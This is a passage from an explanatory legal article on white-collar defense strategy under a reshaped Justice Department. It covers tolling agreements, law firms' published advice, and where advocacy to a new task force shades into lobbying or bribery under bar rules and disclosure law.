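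She might sign anyway, because prosecutors who can't get more time may indict on whatever they can already prove. Refusing may also gain her little. Each false email can be a separate wire fraud, so if she sent another in June 2022, prosecutors could charge that one until June 2027. If some of the evidence is abroad, a judge can suspend the limitation period for up to three years, sometimes without the defense knowing.

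A company can't be arrested, so the 30-day deadline normally doesn't affect it. The only deadline corporate lawyers can negotiate over is the limitation period, and companies that want a settlement commonly sign tolling agreements. A good agreement names the conduct it covers, sets an end date, and doesn't revive claims that have already expired. Counsel could ask the case team to use some of the extra time to notify the task force, so any objection arrives before the company has agreed to terms.

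### What law firms advise

Lawyers have published plenty of advice on dealing with the changing department, but much of it predates the rule's announcement. Day and other lawyers at Gibson Dunn wrote about the Fraud Division. Mayer Brown told clients in the fall that a memo on the division's corporate investigations was "the DOJ's most detailed explanation to date" of its approach, according to MLex. Neither firm could have advised clients on whether to seek a meeting with the task force, because the public hadn't heard of it yet. Anyone giving that advice now is extrapolating from other kinds of cases.

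Arnall Golden Gregory and Kelley Drye were more hopeful about consistent treatment than Day and colleagues, but their views are compatible because a company can face two teams that apply the same written policy differently.

Defense lawyers have also had to pay more attention to the president's priorities. Schwartz, Scheele and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplating the Impact of the Bondi Memos on White Collar Defendants*, suggested that the department might be more attached to those priorities than usual and more inclined to tie them to policies outside law enforcement. They noted that Trump had called himself the country's chief law enforcement officer in a speech at the department. If they are right, a lawyer who explains how a prosecution would affect American AI development may be more persuasive than one who discusses only the evidence. Law360's *5 Midyear White Collar Trends To Watch*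 (2026) described white-collar defense in mid-2026 as "fraught with uncertainty," partly because of the upheaval at the department.

Law firms publish this kind of advice partly to attract clients. They have little to gain from telling readers that a new rule won't affect them, and firms that employ former department officials have a reason to stress the value of knowing people in Washington. A client can ask how many cases a firm has discussed with the task force, though for now the answer may well be none.

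### When advocacy becomes lobbying

Defense lawyers have long asked senior officials to overrule prosecutors, but in 2025 and 2026 their arguments more often seemed to have little to do with guilt or evidence. Adams's lawyers brought up immigration enforcement, and Adani's brought up a planned investment. A lawyer who sees such clients go free has to decide whether to make similar arguments.

Kenneth Notter of the law firm MoloLamken writes in *DOJ Shifts Raise Ethics Questions For White Collar Defense* (2026) that the department's recent practices on clemency and dismissing charges create ethical gray areas for white-collar defense lawyers. He advises them to take precautions while still advocating forcefully for their clients.

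Offering an official a job or money in exchange for dropping a case is bribery. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, lawyers may not suggest that they can improperly influence an official, and they may not charge a criminal defendant a fee that depends on the result. A lawyer who asks a defendant for $2 million if the task force gets the charges dropped would violate the fee rule, even if the lawyer's argument to the task force is proper.

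A promise to build a data center in Ohio is harder to classify. It probably isn't a bribe, because it benefits the public rather than the official personally. But while prosecutors may properly weigh the jobs a conviction would destroy, offering new jobs in return for leniency is different. I think a lawyer should tell officials about the jobs at risk but refuse to offer new ones, although a client who has seen a competitor make such an offer may resent the refusal.

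Disclosure laws leave much of this out of public view. The federal lobbying law generally exempts conversations with an agency about its own criminal investigation, so a lawyer doesn't have to register as a lobbyist to discuss such a case with the task force. The exemption doesn't obviously cover discussing the same case with White House officials, including members of the Super Intelligence Force. Former senior officials generally can't lobby their old department for a year after leaving, and no former official may ever represent a client before the government in a specific case they worked on personally and substantially while in office.

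The safest way for counsel to approach the task force is with a written submission limited to the facts, the law and the department's own policies. Counsel should copy the case team on it and keep notes of any meeting. A later administration could investigate how a case ended, and counsel may then need to show that nobody offered anything.
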